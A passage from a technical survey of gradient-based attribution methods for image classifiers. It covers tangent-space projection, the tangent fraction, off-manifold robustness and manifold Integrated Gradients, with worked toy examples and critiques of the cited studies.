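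Now the bank adds the tax that each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every applicant then satisfies 0.4 × income − tax = 0, so the direction n = (0, 0.4, −1) is normal to the data. Adding n to the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives (0.9, 0.5, −1). A man with an income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in tax, and the two models give him the scores

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.95.

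The same holds for every applicant, so no record of decisions could distinguish the models. Yet gender has the largest weight in one model, and tax has the largest in the other. Adding a large multiple of n would make gender's share of the gradient negligible, even though gender would still decide almost every case.

To project the weights, we use the tangent directions of the plane in which the applicants lie, which are (1, 0, 0) for gender and (0, 1, 0.4) for income and tax together. The second direction has squared length 1.16, and its dot product with the weights is 0.1 for the original model and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the other. Both models' weights therefore have the same projection onto it, (0.1/1.16) × (0, 1, 0.4).

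| | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores tax | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model that uses tax | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Either model after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

The projected gradients are identical, and gender is again by far the most important feature.

### Tangent-space projection

Anders and colleagues propose this repair for classifiers in general and call P∇f(x) a tangent-space-projected explanation. Two functions with the same scores everywhere on the manifold also change at the same rate in every direction along it, so their projected gradients are equal.

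Projection also works for attributions that multiply the gradient by pixel values. For Input × Gradient, Anders and colleagues project only the gradient, which gives x ⊙ P∇f(x). The woman with an income of 0.5 has the attributions (−0.9, 0.05, 0) under one lending model and (−0.9, 0.25, −0.2) under the other. After projection, both become about (−0.9, 0.043, 0.007), which still sums to −0.85. Integrated Gradients is harder to repair because the images along its straight path generally lie off the manifold and have no tangent directions of their own. Anders and colleagues use the P of the image being explained for the whole path, which they found works better in practice.

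They estimated P from neighbouring images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and with autoencoders for CIFAR-10. They regard the computation this step requires as a serious obstacle for larger datasets such as ImageNet.

Projection made the explanations considerably more stable. When two networks had nearly the same outputs but different explanation maps, their projected maps looked very similar. Anders and colleagues confirmed this by measuring structural similarity, correlation and mean squared difference. The projected maps still agreed more closely than the originals, though not perfectly, for pairs of networks meant to disagree after projection. They were also less speckled, as expected if much of the speckle came from random normal components.

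Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since a map that gave every pixel a score of zero would be perfectly stable. The experiment shows that most of the disagreement between these networks lay outside the estimated tangent directions, but it does not show that the part of each explanation along those directions explains the decision well.

Projection also cannot remove every arbitrary part of a gradient. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Explanation methods usually take the gradient before this step. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every class score can change the gradients at will without changing any probability. For two-pixel images, let the scores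 of two classes be x₁ and 0, and add 5x₂ to both. The gradient of the first class changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5). If the pixels are always equal, the projected gradient changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (3, 3), because the added gradient has a component along the manifold, which P preserves. Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids the problem, since the added function cancels.

### What architecture and regularization determine

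Parts of training other than the images, such as the architecture, can determine a classifier's behavior along normal directions that the images don't constrain. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of network without activation functions. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every value from the layer below, while a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. Both can represent any linear classifier, so the data leave the same classifiers open to both.

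Training nevertheless gives the fully connected and convolutional networks different weights. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that some weights separate the two classes perfectly. Under this assumption, the usual loss makes the weights grow without limit, so the initial values become a shrinking share of them. The fully connected network's weights approach the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 for its correct class. The convolutional network instead tends toward weights made up of few spatial frequencies, and this tendency gets stronger with depth.

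Suppose the second of two pixels is always half the first, and the sign of the first determines the class. The fully connected network approaches weights proportional to (0.8, 0.4), which have no normal part. For two pixels, the spatial frequencies are the sum and the difference of the weights. A network with one convolutional layer therefore approaches weights proportional to (0.67, 0.67), whose difference is zero. Both sets of weights give the image (1, 0.5) a score of 1, but the convolutional network's weights have a normal part of about (−0.13, 0.27). Training from almost any starting point leads to the same result, so this normal part is a reproducible consequence of the architecture, and projection would erase it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes another preference in linear networks whose weight matrices are diagonal. These theorems do not extend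 to the nonlinear networks that classify photographs, but they show that the part of the weights not fixed by the data need not be random.

Regularization determines the normal part more directly. One form penalizes the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖², which is the sum of the squared lengths of the tangent and normal parts. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that a classifier needs the tangent part to distinguish real images, but can reduce the normal part without fitting those images any worse. In the example with two equal pixels, the penalty is 13 for the weights (3, −2), 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), which have no normal part.

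Srinivas and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with several forms of regularization at various strengths. They then added random noise to the images, either along the tangent directions of an autoencoder or at right angles to them (normal noise), and measured how much the outputs changed. With little or no regularization, the networks responded more strongly to normal noise than to tangent noise. As regularization increased, the response to normal noise fell steadily, while the response to tangent noise stayed roughly constant. The response to tangent noise fell only at high regularization strengths, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

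The results support the claim that training leaves normal directions poorly controlled, but only for lightly regularized networks. In a moderately regularized network, training has pushed the normal part of the gradient towards zero, so P∇f(x) is close to ∇f(x). The measurements also depend on how well the autoencoder learned the data. If it missed a texture that real photographs contain, the experiment would count a classifier's legitimate response to that texture as sensitivity to noise in normal directions.

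### Whether an explanation should ignore the rest

The normal part of a gradient belongs to the classifier that a developer deploys, even if that part is arbitrary. Melamed and colleagues prove that for some two-layer networks, a single normal direction can reverse the decision for any image in the data subspace, often with a small change. With D = 784 and d = 32, the conditions of the proof allow at most three hidden units, but they observed similar sensitivity in larger networks. Someone who wants to know how such a network might fail therefore needs to see the normal part.

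The lending example shows another drawback of projection. The model with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) does not use the tax figure, so correcting an error in that figure could never change its decision. The projected explanation still gives tax a weight of 0.034. This is accurate for realistic changes, in which tax rises by 0.4 whenever income rises by 1, because the explanation then gives a score increase of 0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034 = 0.1, which matches the model's. But it is false as a description of the program. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines this conflict for Shapley values.

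The division of credit between income and tax also depends on the units. If the bank recorded tax in units a tenth as large, tax would be 4 times income, and the tangent direction would be (0, 1, 4). Projecting the same model would give income a weight of 0.006 and tax a weight of 0.024, so tax would receive four times as much credit as income, even though the model uses income but not tax. This is less of a problem for images because pixels share a unit, but the choice of distance measure between images has a similar effect.

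The treatment of gender is more troubling. Gender takes only two values in the data, so the applicants lie on two parallel lines, like the separate classes whose attribution went blank after projection. Strictly, the only tangent direction is (0, 1, 0.4), and the projected weights are (0, 0.086, 0.034). Gender disappears from the explanation of a model that decides almost entirely by gender. Anders and colleagues avoid this by projecting onto the plane that contains both lines. This is sensible for a linear model, because the scores on the two lines determine the weight of gender. A flexible network could have any gradient in the gender direction on both lines and still make the same decisions, so we could learn nothing about the discrimination from its gradient there, with or without projection. We could detect the discrimination by comparing the network's scores for a man and a woman with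 the same income.

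## Do attributions along the manifold explain more?

Projecting gradients onto the tangent directions gives the same explanation to classifiers that agree on real images. A method that scored every pixel zero would do the same, so this agreement doesn't show that the explanations are informative. Bordt and colleagues hypothesized that attributions are "more structured and explanatory" the closer they lie to the tangent directions. A viewer can make sense of a change along the manifold, such as a 3 whose gap has started to close, whereas a change perpendicular to it looks like noise.

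### Digits with a known manifold

Nobody knows the true tangent directions of a scanned digit, so Bordt and colleagues made new digits in four steps:

1. They trained a variant of the β-VAE with k = 10 on MNIST.
2. They trained a labelling network to recover the original labels from the autoencoder's reconstructions, which it did for 96% of test images.
3. They decoded random codes into new images and labelled them with this network. They kept each image with a probability equal to the square of the network's confidence, which removed many shapes that fell between two digits.
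4. They computed the decoder's Jacobian at each code. Its columns span the exact tangent directions, because every image came from the decoder.

The classifier they wanted to explain, a small convolutional network, reached over 99% accuracy on these digits (D = 1,024, d = 10).

For handwritten letters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, they instead trained the classifier on reconstructions of the real images, so it never received any detail that the autoencoder had lost.

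### The tangent fraction

The tangent fraction of an attribution E, ‖PE‖/‖E‖, is the length of its tangent part divided by its total length. It is 1 if E is tangent to the manifold and 0 if E is normal to it.

On the toy sheet of images (z₁, z₂, z₁²), the scores x₃ and x₁² have the same projected gradient at (1, 0, 1), namely (0.4, 0, 0.8), which has length √0.8 = 0.894. The full gradient of x₃ is (0, 0, 1), which has length 1, so its tangent fraction is 0.894. The full gradient of x₁² is (2, 0, 0), which has length 2, so its tangent fraction is 0.447. The tangent fraction therefore depends on how a classifier behaves off the manifold, even though the projected gradient does not.

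A random vector has a tangent fraction of about √(d/D), the share of its length that projection preserves. This random level is 0.82 for the toy sheet, which makes 0.894 unremarkable, but only 0.1 for the generated digits. Bordt and colleagues obtained these averages for the digits:

| Attribution | Mean tangent fraction |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.31 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.40 |
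| Gradient of an adversarially trained classifier | 0.68 |

A gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.31 has only about 10% of its squared length in the ten tangent directions. Such a gradient is still far from random, since the average tangent direction contains about eleven times as much of the squared length as the average normal direction. Even with a tangent fraction of 0.68, more than half of the squared length lies in the normal directions.

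Bordt and colleagues also showed the two parts of each attribution separately. The normal parts looked like unrelated red and blue spots, while the tangent parts had recognizable shapes, many of which made sense as explanations. For an image of a 3, for example, the regions that would turn it into an 8 counted against the prediction.

They compared the gradient with Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on six datasets and report that all three methods raised the tangent fraction on every dataset. But they also write that SmoothGrad improved on the gradient for the digits only after they had enlarged the images to 256 by 256 pixels. Input × Gradient did best on the digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad did best on the letters and both medical datasets. They repeated the digit experiment ten times from scratch, including the autoencoder, and in one run no method seemed to beat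 the gradient.

The random level for the X-rays is also in doubt. Bordt and colleagues give it as 0.20, but the sizes they list (D = 57,344 and k = 7,168) imply 0.35. Their plot for this dataset runs only from 0.15 to 0.40, so if the level is 0.35, many of the attributions would be no better aligned than noise. A level of 0.20 would be right if the images had three colour channels instead of one.

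Part of Input × Gradient's lead on the digits may come from multiplying by the pixel values. Most of a digit image is black background, where the multiplication makes the attribution zero whatever the gradient is. If 200 of the 1,024 pixels are bright and the tangent directions involve only those, multiplying random noise by the image confines it to 200 dimensions and raises its expected tangent fraction from 0.1 to √(10/200) = 0.22. The multiplication adds no information about the classifier, so the fair comparison for the 0.40 would be noise that has also been multiplied by the image.

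### What viewers preferred

Bordt and colleagues tested whether people see a difference by showing pairs of pictures to 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning. The students did not know that the pictures were explanations. For CIFAR-10, they saw a photograph with two attributions and chose the attribution that better highlighted the object. For the digits, they chose the more structured of two pictures. They could also answer that the two were similar.

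| Comparison | Mean tangent fractions | Chose the higher | Chose the lower | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Input × Gradient against gradient | 0.43 and 0.27 | 217 | 36 | 47 |
| Digits: tangent part against normal part | 1 and 0 | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| Digits: two attributions for the same image | 0.38 and 0.32 | 315 | 143 | 142 |

The preference is clear in all three tasks, and the last is the most interesting because the preference appears even when the tangent fractions are close. But the instructions for the digit tasks illustrated "structured" with a letter A and "unstructured" with randomly placed dots. This in effect taught the students to pick the picture that looked more like a character, and tangent directions of digits look like parts of characters. The question in the CIFAR-10 task was more relevant, but multiplying a gradient by the pixel values copies some of the photograph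 into the attribution, which could help outline the object regardless of what the classifier does.

None of the questions concerned the classifier, so the study measured what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The students could hardly have judged anything else without access to the network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Bordt and colleagues also ran remove-and-retrain, a test that doesn't depend on human judgment. It ranks the pixels of every image with an attribution method, replaces the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value, and trains a new classifier on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the more useful information the removed pixels contained. On the generated digits, Input × Gradient ranked the pixels best of the four methods and also had the highest tangent fraction.

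On the digits, a pixel ranking that ignores the classifier beat all four attribution methods. Bordt and colleagues scored each pixel by the tangent fraction of a change to that pixel alone, which is the square root of the pixel's diagonal entry in P. For the toy image (1, 0, 1), the scores are 0.45, 1 and 0.89. They would be the same for a classifier that used only the first pixel.

This result weakens the test as evidence for the hypothesis. The pixels that vary among realistic digits are mostly those that distinguish one digit from another, so removing them hurts any classifier. An attribution can therefore score well on the test by describing the data, whether or not it describes the network. Bordt and colleagues point out that the ranking would fail if the images also contained objects irrelevant to the label, since these vary too.

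### Is alignment necessary or sufficient?

A high tangent fraction is not enough to show that an attribution explains the classifier, because a random tangent direction has a tangent fraction of 1 and no connection to the classifier. As Bordt and colleagues point out, such a direction fails the test of Adebayo and colleagues, since randomizing the network's weights doesn't change it. Projecting any attribution onto the tangent space also raises its tangent fraction to 1, so the tangent fraction can't be used to judge whether projection improved the attribution. Nor does a high tangent fraction count in favour of a method that maximizes it, such as the one in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025), which chooses the baseline of Integrated Gradients to make the attribution as tangent as possible.

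Alignment also doesn't track how well a network has learned the classes. Bordt and colleagues found that, on the digits, the gradient's tangent fraction started at the random level, rose quickly during the first steps of training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Gradients also became partly aligned when the labels were random, so some of the alignment comes from the images alone. The linear classifiers discussed earlier suggest an explanation, since each training step adds a multiple of a training image to their weights whether the label is right or wrong.

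The first version of the paper nevertheless proposed alignment as a necessary condition for an explanation, which would rule out a normal component even if the classifier responds strongly to it. Someone looking for a network's weaknesses would reject this condition, as discussed earlier, and the paper's own theorem is another reason to doubt it.

The theorem shows that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have gradients normal to the manifold on about half of the data. The proof, which builds on earlier work by Shah and others, constructs an example:

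1. The data lie on a closed curve (d = 1) in D dimensions. Most of it follows the edges of a cube, and half of its length runs parallel to the x₁ axis while the other half runs at right angles to it.
2. The label is the sign of x₁. A thin band around x₁ = 0 contains no data, so the two classes are separate.
3. The classifier is an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with the largest possible margin between the classes. Its gradient at every data point is very close to (0.5, 0, …, 0).
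4. Where the curve runs parallel to the x₁ axis, this gradient is tangent. Everywhere else, it is normal. After rounding the corners to make the curve smooth, each case still covers more than 49% of the data.

In three dimensions, for example, one edge goes from (−0.5, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0), where the tangent fraction is 1. The next edge goes from there to (0.5, 1, 0), where the tangent fraction is 0.

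Bordt and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not align gradients, so developers have to change the architecture or the training. But the gradient in this example is a correct explanation at every point, because the label and the classifier depend only on x₁ and the gradient assigns all importance to x₁. Treating alignment as a necessary condition would rule out this explanation on half of the data, and projection would replace it with zeros there, as it did for the classes on two parallel lines.

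In the shorter workshop version of 2023, Bordt and colleagues describe attributions along the manifold as more "perceptually-aligned" instead of more "explanatory", and they drop the word "necessary" from the criterion. They also leave out the theorem and the remove-and-retrain result, though perhaps only because of the page limit. The new wording fits the evidence better, because it concerns how attributions look to people. With it, they also concede that their experiments had not established that tangent attributions explain more. They still cite the CIFAR-10 task as evidence that tangent attributions do explain more, but the students' preference for the map that better highlighted a frog does not show that the classifier used the frog.

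### Training a classifier to have aligned gradients

The largest tangent fractions came from changing the classifier through adversarial training. This method alters each training image by taking repeated steps along the gradient of the classifier's error, aiming to raise the error as much as possible while keeping the alteration below a set length. It then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. On the generated digits, adversarial training raised the gradient's mean tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. It also raised the fraction on CIFAR-10 and both medical datasets, and prevented the decline in alignment during training.

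One can also train for alignment directly. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured the tangent fraction of face classifiers, with tangent directions from the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two ordinary classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above the random level. They then continued training with a term that rewards a high tangent fraction:

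| Classifier | Tangent fraction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% |
| Trained for alignment, model A | 0.253 | 94.92% |
| Trained for alignment, model B | 0.339 | 93.75% |
| Trained for alignment, model C | 0.406 | 91.80% |

Accuracy fell at every step. If the part of the gradient normal to the manifold were only a leftover from training, removing it should not have lowered accuracy. The drop may mean that the classifiers used details that lie normal to the VAE's manifold, or that the extra term made training harder in other ways. In either case, a better-looking gradient from a retrained classifier doesn't explain the original classifier's decisions.

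### Off-manifold robustness

Adversarial training does not involve an autoencoder, so it is surprising that it should turn gradients towards the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by what they call off-manifold robustness. A classifier has this property if normal noise changes its output less than tangent noise does. They add random noise u to an image and measure the share of the response that the normal part of the noise causes by itself:

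ρ = E[f(x + (I − P)u) − f(x)]² / E[f(x + u) − f(x)]².

For very small noise, this share depends only on the tangent fraction:

1. To first order, f(x + u) − f(x) is the dot product of ∇f(x) and u.
2. If the noise is independent in each pixel with variance σ², the average square of this dot product is σ²‖∇f(x)‖².
3. Keeping only the normal part of the noise has the same effect as keeping only the normal part of the gradient, so the average square becomes σ²‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖².
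4. Dividing the second average by the first gives ρ = ‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖², which is 1 minus the square of the tangent fraction.

ρ is 0.2 for the toy score x₃ and 0.8 for x₁². For the generated digits, a tangent fraction of 0.31 corresponds to ρ = 0.90, and the adversarially trained classifier's tangent fraction of 0.68 corresponds to ρ = 0.54.

Since ρ and the tangent fraction carry the same information, the explanation has to come from training, not from the theorem. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier trained with a gradient penalty can lose its sensitivity in directions normal to the manifold without fitting real images any worse. They extend this argument to other forms of robust training, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of it for neural networks.

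Their CIFAR-10 experiment, described earlier, fits this account. They also compared each classifier's gradients with the score of a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images. Their measure of similarity, LPIPS, compares how an older image classifier represents two pictures internally, and it agrees well with human judgments. As they strengthened the regularization, the networks passed through three regimes:

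| Regime | Response to normal noise | Response to tangent noise | Accuracy | Similarity of gradients to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below the tangent response | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

The pattern held for gradient penalties, training with added noise, and adversarial training. On ImageNet, similarity to the score also rose with robustness, but on a 64×64-pixel version it fell again when the training was excessive.

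The left end of this range is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Bordt and colleagues. Noise of a fixed length should change the output more in normal directions than in tangent directions only if the gradient's tangent fraction is below the random level. Srinivas and colleagues found this for weakly regularized networks, but the CIFAR-10 gradients in the user study had an average tangent fraction of 0.27, above the random level of 0.22. One possible reason is that Bordt and colleagues trained on reconstructions, which lie exactly on the learned manifold, unlike photographs.

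For their main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues compared the summed gradients of all ten class scores with the score from a diffusion model that ignores classes. This sum is arbitrary, since adding the same function to every class score changes the sum but not the predictions. They found no qualitative difference when they repeated the comparison for single classes, but single class scores are arbitrary in the same way. The experiment shows that robust classifiers have gradients that resemble the structure of images, but it does not test whether those gradients describe how the classifier chooses between classes.

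Zaher and colleagues already rely on this result. They measure distances between images with a matrix G that comes from adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, and they cite off-manifold robustness as a reason to expect these classifiers to follow the manifold.

### What an ideal classifier's gradient would be

The name "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class for every image. Srinivas and colleagues argue that its gradients are tangent to the manifold. By Bayes' rule, if all classes are equally common,

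∇ln p(y|x) = ∇ln p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ln p(x|j),

where p(x|y) is the density of images in class y and the sum runs over all classes j. If every gradient on the right is tangent to the manifold, so is their combination.

The densities have no gradients off the manifold until they are blurred with a little noise. The argument then depends on how the classes are arranged. If all classes lie on one manifold, moving away from it lowers every class's density by the same factor, so the normal parts of the gradients cancel. If they lie on separate manifolds, the normal parts can differ. Suppose one class lies on the line x₂ = 0 and the other on x₂ = 1, with equal densities along the lines and noise of standard deviation σ. The log ratio of the two densities is (2x₂ − 1)/(2σ²), and its gradient is (0, 1/σ²), so the optimal classifier's gradient is normal to both lines. This matters in practice because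 Brown and colleagues give evidence that image classes may form separate pieces.

Srinivas and colleagues also use the equation to correct the original hypothesis. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, such as the background behind a cat or dog, which does not. The distractor contributes the same gradient to every class density. Since the probabilities p(j|x) add up to 1, these contributions cancel, and the optimal classifier's gradient involves only the signal. Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients look meaningful when they follow the signal manifold, the set along which the signal varies, instead of the whole data manifold.

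Srinivas and colleagues built a dataset of images that contain a digit and, above or below it, the letter A. Moving the letter produces another realistic image, so the movement is a tangent direction. An attribution that highlights only the letter could therefore have a tangent fraction of 1, even though the letter has nothing to do with the label. When they added noise to either the digit or the letter, an ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to it.

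In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) reported results on four image classification benchmarks suggesting that the gradients of ordinary classifiers may fail badly at picking out the relevant features. Srinivas and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues found the gradients of robust classifiers did highlight the relevant regions.

The signal manifold is a better standard than the data manifold, but it is harder to use because a decoder trained on images alone cannot separate signal from distractor. In MNIST, the whole digit is signal, and in datasets with many varied classes, the background may also help predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues concede that when everything is signal, even the optimal classifier's gradient can't single out a few important pixels.

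### The density hidden in a classifier

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* gives an older explanation of structured gradients that does not involve a manifold. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a classifier's predictions do not determine the gradients of its class scores, and ask why ordinary networks' gradients have any structure when training constrains them so little.

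Srinivas and Fleuret answer that the class scores also define a model of the images. If fᵢ(x) is the score for class i, the softmax function gives p(i|x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities if exp(fᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, is treated as the joint density of image x and class i. With equally common classes, the gradient of fᵢ is ∇ln p(x|i), the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class i according to this implicit density. They propose that gradients look meaningful to the extent that the implicit density resembles the true one.

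They tested this by changing the implicit density through training. Score matching, a method for fitting a density through its gradients, minimizes the average over the training images of

tr ∇²fᵢ(x) + ½‖∇fᵢ(x)‖²,

where the first term is the sum of the second derivatives of fᵢ. That term rewards densities that peak at real images, and the second discourages steep ones. Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and the model is f(x) = −ax²/2. The average is then −a + a²/2, which is smallest at the correct value, a = 1.

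Srinivas and Fleuret trained four networks on CIFAR-100: an ordinary one, one with score matching, one that did the opposite by raising the second derivatives, and one with only a penalty on the gradient's length. To test the implicit densities, they started from random images, changed them to raise the score of a chosen class, and measured how often an independent classifier recognized that class.

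| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradients looked clearer in the two networks that generated more recognizable images, and noisiest in the network trained to do the opposite. This supports the link between density and the gradients' appearance. Unexpectedly, a simple gradient penalty did better than score matching, which Srinivas and Fleuret left unexplained. Later work on off-manifold robustness offers a possible reason, which is that the penalty mainly removes the part of the gradient normal to the manifold.

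The account works less well for ordinary classifiers, whose gradients it was meant to explain. The ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so the density was a poor model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret did not explain why ordinary training should bring the implicit density close to the true one.

Srinivas and Fleuret's most awkward result for attribution is that gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks ranked pixels for the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. They tested each ranking by replacing the pixels it placed lowest with the image's mean value and measuring how far accuracy fell. A good ranking should leave accuracy high. As with the tangent scores in the remove-and-retrain test, information about the data outperformed information about the network being explained. They concluded that gradients of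 class scores describe the implicit density more than the classification, and advised against using them as explanations. For those who use them anyway, they recommended networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

Bordt and colleagues relate the density account to the manifold. If the implicit density matches the true one and the data are spread evenly through a thin band around a manifold, the density does not change in directions normal to the manifold, so the gradient is tangent to it. If the density instead falls off with distance from the manifold, the gradient is tangent only at images exactly on the manifold. Slightly off it, the gradient's normal component can dominate. They suggest canceling this component by dividing each class's density by the overall density.

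Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the density objective more directly in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained classifiers whose scores define a density in this way, keeping the architecture and data fixed and changing only the balance between predicting labels and modelling images. At an intermediate balance, the classifiers' attributions best matched the regions that people had clicked on as useful for recognizing an object.

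A network trained only to model images uses no labels, so training fixes only the sum of exp(fⱼ(x)) over all classes, and the gradient of any single class score is again arbitrary. Improvement therefore need not be steady towards the generative end, although the simplest reading of the density account implies that it would be.

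## Integrated Gradients along paths on the manifold

The tangent fraction describes an attribution's direction at a single image, but Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at the images on the straight line from the baseline to the image being explained. With a black baseline, these are dimmed copies of that image, some far darker than anything in the training set. Several methods therefore replace the straight line with a path that follows a learned manifold.

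### How a path assigns credit

Let x(t) be a smooth path of images that starts at the baseline, x(0) = x̄, and ends at the image to explain, x(1) = x. The attribution of pixel i along this path is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x(t)) · xᵢ′(t) dt.

At each moment, the product inside the integral is the rate at which the movement of pixel i changes the score. By the chain rule, these rates add up to the total rate of change of the score, so

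Σ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) f(x(t)) dt = f(x) − f(x̄).

Completeness therefore holds for every path. On a straight line, xᵢ′(t) is always xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, and the formula reduces to Integrated Gradients.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, for a given path, this integral is the only rule that meets certain conditions. These include completeness, linearity in the score, and independence from the speed of travel along the path. Each pixel's attribution must also depend only on that pixel's own contributions along the path. Anyone who accepts these conditions can change the attributions only by changing the path or its starting point.

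Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) illustrates this with the score x₁x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 between the images (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight path between them gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5. A path that raises x₁ from 0 to 1 before changing x₂ gives the first pixel 0, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ = 0, and gives the second pixel 1.

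The toy decoder's images form the sheet (z₁, z₂, z₁²), and a straight line from the baseline (−1, 0, 1) to the image to explain, (1, 0, 1), leaves this sheet. The line's midpoint is (0, 0, 1), but the image on the sheet with the same first two pixels is (0, 0, 0). Integrated Gradients uses the gradient at that midpoint, even though training on images from the sheet may not determine it. The shortest path on the sheet instead passes through the images (s, 0, s²) as s goes from −1 to 1, so the third pixel darkens from 1 to 0 and then brightens back to 1.

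Suppose the score is x₁x₃, which changes by 2 between the two images. On the straight line, the third pixel's value is constant, so the attributions are (2, 0, 0). On the sheet, the first pixel's attribution is ∫ s² ds = 2/3 and the third pixel's is ∫ s · 2s ds = 4/3. The third pixel therefore has the larger attribution even though its value is the same in both images.

However, following a path on the manifold does not remove the influence of the gradient's normal part. The score x₁³ equals x₁x₃ at every image on the sheet, but its attributions along the same path are (2, 0, 0). The normal part is perpendicular to the path, so its contributions cancel in the sum over pixels, but they remain in the individual attributions. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent directions at every step would give both scores the attributions (0.67, 0, 1.33). A method that follows the manifold without projecting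 the gradient can therefore still give different explanations for classifiers that agree on all realistic images.

### Manifold Integrated Gradients

Zaher and colleagues use only the path. Their method, Manifold Integrated Gradients, integrates along geodesics, the shortest paths on the surface that a decoder produces. They applied it to photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford Pets) and 102 kinds of flowers, in these steps:

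1. Train a VAE on the photographs, together with some all-black and all-white images. The loss includes an extra term that compares images by the features a neural network finds in them, which reduces blur.
2. Pass every photograph through the VAE and train the classifier on the reconstructions, with the original labels.
3. Encode the baseline and the image to explain, and find the geodesic between their two codes with the method of Shao and colleagues, in at most 300 rounds of gradient descent. Each round moves the decoded images between the two ends towards the average of their neighbours.
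4. Decode the codes along the geodesic into a sequence of images.
5. At each image, multiply the classifier's gradient by the change to the next image, pixel by pixel, and add up the results.

Shao and colleagues saved computation in the search for geodesics by using the encoder's Jacobian in place of the decoder's. Zaher and colleagues found that accurate geodesics needed the decoder's Jacobian. They never compute the whole matrix, because gradient descent needs only its product with one vector at a time.

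In one example, the area around a dog's nose appears early on the geodesic, the other features follow, and the classifier's score rises gradually. Along the straight line from black, every feature brightens at once, so the score rises steeply near the start and then stays almost flat. The gradients on the flat stretch are mostly noise, but Integrated Gradients still adds them to the attribution.

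Step 1 adds plain black and white images to the training set because the VAE could not otherwise reproduce them, and the comparison with Integrated Gradients required the usual black baseline. This puts the baseline on the learned manifold, but not on the manifold of photographs, since no pet photograph is completely black. The training set also contains nothing between a black image and a dog. The decoder fills this gap, like the gaps between classes, with images that have no counterpart in the training set, and nothing in JᵀJ makes a geodesic avoid them. At least the start of each path therefore passes through images that are no more realistic than dimmed photographs.

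The learned manifold is also high-dimensional. The images have D = 110,592 values and the codes have k = 9,216, so k is a twelfth of D but hundreds of times the published neighbour-based estimates of d for photographs. Such a manifold excludes most pixel noise but probably includes many unrealistic images.

Step 2 changes which classifier is explained. A hospital with a classifier trained on ordinary X-rays would have to replace it to apply the whole procedure. The hospital could skip step 2 and use the geodesic with its existing network, but the attributions would then add up to the difference between the scores of two reconstructions, and those scores may differ from the scores of the original images.

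### Infidelity and sensitivity

Zaher and colleagues evaluated the attributions with two measures. Infidelity tests whether an attribution A predicts what happens when the image changes. For a random change ξ, it is

E[ ( Σ ξᵢAᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − ξ)) )² ].

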